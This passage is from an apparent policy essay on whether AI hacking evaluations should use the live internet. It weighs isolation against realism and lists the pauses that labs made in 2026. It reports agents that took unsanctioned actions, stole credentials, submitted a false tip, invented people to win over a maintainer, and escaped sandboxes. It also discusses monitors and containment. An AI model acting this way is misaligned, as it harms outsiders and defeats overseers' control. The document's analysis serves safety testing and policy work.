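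Separate tests would miss some combinations, such as a model without safeguards that finds a leaked password online and uses it to break into a company's network. A tester could plant a fake password in a simulated web page, but only if they had already thought of that route.

### Who bears the risk?

AI testers can ask a company for permission to let an agent attack it, whereas a virologist can't ask everyone whom an escaped flu virus might infect. Xbow's agents, for example, look for security holes in clients' systems with the clients' permission. A tester could recruit a few volunteer companies and have the network block every other address.

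Permission to test a target would have to cover whatever an agent might reach from it. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reports that Xbow once forgot to switch on its guardrails during a lab test. The agent got into a system and took credentials that let it explore the target's internal messaging and cloud accounts.

When a test could affect outsiders who haven't agreed to it, testers need some estimate of how often agents go out of bounds. AISI had relevant figures before its July test went wrong. On July 21 it announced that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI defined cheating as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Most such cheating need not affect outsiders, but on an open network some of it will.

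A week later, AISI stopped its test. Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). If each of ten more Mythos 5 runs independently carried the same risk, the chance of at least one unsanctioned action would be about 90%. The real runs were not independent, since later agents reused accounts left by an earlier one. Even so, nobody could now justify repeating that set-up by arguing that unsanctioned actions were unlikely.

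The size of the harm is much less certain. The escapes of 2026 were far milder than a pandemic, but a malicious change to widely used software could reach many thousands of computers. Anyone who multiplied these guesses together would probably have the same problem as Lipsitch, Inglesby and Fouchier.

### Realism against isolation

Irregular favours controlled internet access for tests. In one of its scenarios, an employee at a medium-sized company uses a model to get at a confidential database. Irregular argues that this kind of scenario is less realistic without outside access, so testing it does less to reduce the danger after release. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told reporters that testers have to get as close as possible to the threat they are measuring (Insurance Journal, *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks*, 2026).

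The Hugging Face attack offers some support for this. The agents used keys that strangers had left in a public dataset, a rented program belonging to somebody else, and a website screenshot service. A designer probably wouldn't have put all of these into a simulated network. *Anthropic Is Banishing Its Model Evals From the Internet* (Pearl, 2026) reports a related objection from Ruizhe Li, a computer scientist. Li thinks that developers who isolate their models will test a "neutered" version and won't see how the model fails in realistic use.

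Irregular's own incidents don't support its case, though, because nobody had meant those tests to be online. Their designers could have closed the network and still measured everything they had planned to measure.

People who favour isolation point out that a realistic test can harm people outside it if it goes wrong. "Letting your model loose on the internet has a blast radius," Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios. Isolation is also the older practice, since security firms have kept malicious software in disconnected sandboxes for a generation. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records that, after AISI's incident, some critics thought it obvious that the models should never have had open access.

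Both large developers have since isolated their evaluations much more. On October 9, Anthropic announced that it had cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations, including those unrelated to hacking. One reason was that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, had submitted a false tip through a form on a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Its instructions had not ruled out submitting forms.

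The tip did little damage because the receiving system flagged it as spam. But the model needed no special ability to send it, so a developer that disconnects only its most dangerous tests will still leave open some ways of bothering or harming strangers.

Two weeks later, OpenAI adopted a similar rule for training its most advanced models. It did not adopt an air gap (complete disconnection from outside networks) because staff need some connections to run and monitor experiments. In practice, the choice is therefore between an open network and one with a few narrow connections that still need guarding.

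### What can stand in for the live internet?

A simulated network is the most established substitute. The agent attacks real software on real machines, so a successful break-in is good evidence of ability. But somebody has to build everything the agent might find. An invented company lacks the forgotten accounts that a real one accumulates over the years, and it usually has no staff to deceive or defenders to get past. A low score may therefore be due as much to the sparse environment as to the model's lack of ability.

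A second model can also simulate the tools. When the agent issues a command, the second model writes the output a computer might have returned, and no command runs. Anthropic used this method to test whether a model trained on flawed tasks would attack outside companies, which let the model misbehave without affecting anyone.

This works better for studying conduct than ability. If the imitator replies that an attack succeeded, the tester still doesn't know whether it would have worked on a real machine. Over hundreds of steps, the imitator may also contradict itself, which could reveal to the agent that the responses are simulated. But when AISI later reconstructed its incident with simulated responses, Mythos 5 continued the attack, so the method can reproduce at least some conduct seen on the live internet.

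Recorded web pages suit tests that depend on finding information. OpenAI has built what it calls an "offline world" from indexed and cached web content (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Built a Giant Fake Internet for Its Agents to Use*). Agents can search it and communicate with one another inside it. Haiku 4.5 could have read the murder page in such a system, and its tip would not have reached anyone outside.

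However, an agent working with recorded web pages can't open an account, rent a server or persuade a stranger unless the testers simulate each of these. The pages also go out of date, and the agent may infer from a missing page that it is not on the real internet. OpenAI has not stated whether it wants its agents to believe the offline world is real.

An offline world also needs a secure boundary. OpenAI had its own models attack the new system, including an upcoming one called GPT-6 Astra Cyber, and they escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also reports escapes from hardened virtual machines and messages between supposedly isolated tasks. It was much better to find these routes in a supervised search than in an ordinary test, but they show that recorded pages alone don't keep an agent offline.

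All three substitutes take time to build, and outside evaluators have little time. Canal told Axios that they used to get about five weeks with a model before its release and now sometimes get five days. Evaluators would need to build and check shared environments well before a model arrives. Otherwise, opening the network will remain the quickest way to make a test realistic.

### The cost of not testing

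A cancelled test can also harm people who never agreed to the risk. If a model can plan an effective attack and nobody finds out before its release, that ability is first tested on the public. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) warns that models able to hack companies or help make bioweapons could reach users before anyone knows what they can do. A developer can withdraw a hosted model but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

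AISI describes its July incident as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover before more capable models come into wide use. This argument has some merit, because nobody had built a simulation in which an agent invents several people to win over a software maintainer, and the live test revealed that a model would do it. Testers can now study the behaviour offline, so the same argument can't justify a second live test.

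The three questions therefore rule out fewer tests than they might seem to. A written biology test of a model with its safeguards off usually passes, because the answers matter and testers can keep the text secret. A sealed hacking test of a new model also passes if someone has checked the isolation and the result will affect how the developer uses or releases the model. A test that puts an unguarded model on the open internet should fail unless the testers can name the decision that depends on it, explain why an offline version would not be enough, and stop the model before it affects anyone who has not agreed.

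When a test fails these questions, the developer should assume the model has the ability the test would have measured. This makes cancelling the test expensive, since the developer may lose customers or delay release for months because of an ability the model doesn't have. That expense also gives developers a reason to pay for better substitutes.

### What stopped in the summer of 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes this and several other pauses, some of which affected training as well as tests. Anthropic published its own list on August 31.

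| What stopped | For how long | Terms for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's advanced models running code or internet tools on research clusters | A limited route returned "fairly quickly"; the rest returned case by case | Stronger isolation for each kind of work |
| OpenAI's reward-based training of models meant for release | Two weeks | Hardened environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | Still on hold on August 18 | Evidence of good conduct from smaller runs |
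| Many of OpenAI's tests and training runs with Astra | Still on hold on August 18 | A move to the strictest security; safety research goes first |
| Anthropic's internal hacking tests | Briefly, from July 23 | A monitor that blocks escapes; better isolation for high-risk tests |
| Outside hacking tests of Anthropic's unreleased models | Running again by August 31 | Partners follow Anthropic's new rules |
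| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks; some still stopped on August 31 | A similar monitor, with manual review for some |
| Live internet in all Anthropic's internal evaluations | Announced on October 9, with no end date | Proof that monitoring reliably catches misconduct |

AISI cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models, and Irregular disabled the scenario with the matching company name. When OpenAI announced its offline world on October 23, it was already resuming frontier training with the new defences in place.

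OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, and it reports that these restrictions caused great expense and delay to its research. Most of them were still short compared with the American funding pause, in which virologists waited three years and an outside body then decided which projects could go ahead. The AI developers set most of their own terms and judged for themselves when they had met them.

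The terms also deal mainly with how to run a test safely, and much less with whether to run it. Anthropic went furthest in October, when it dropped some public evaluations and switched others to offline versions or rebuilt them so that they no longer accessed live websites. OpenAI promised in the summer to review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. That would be a natural place to ask for a written answer to the three questions.

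### Models that staff doubt they can contain

In November, some Anthropic and OpenAI employees raised doubts that go beyond individual tests. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and internal tests have shown that these are hard to contain or control. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop.

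These are staff opinions rather than published test results, so outsiders can't tell how serious the containment failures were. The opinions are consistent with the results from October, when OpenAI's models attacked its new defences.

Employees are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but the Hugging Face attack came mostly from a model that OpenAI never planned to release. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold models back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could delay its releases. If a developer can't contain a model well enough to test it, letting staff use it with tools and access to company systems is also hard to justify.
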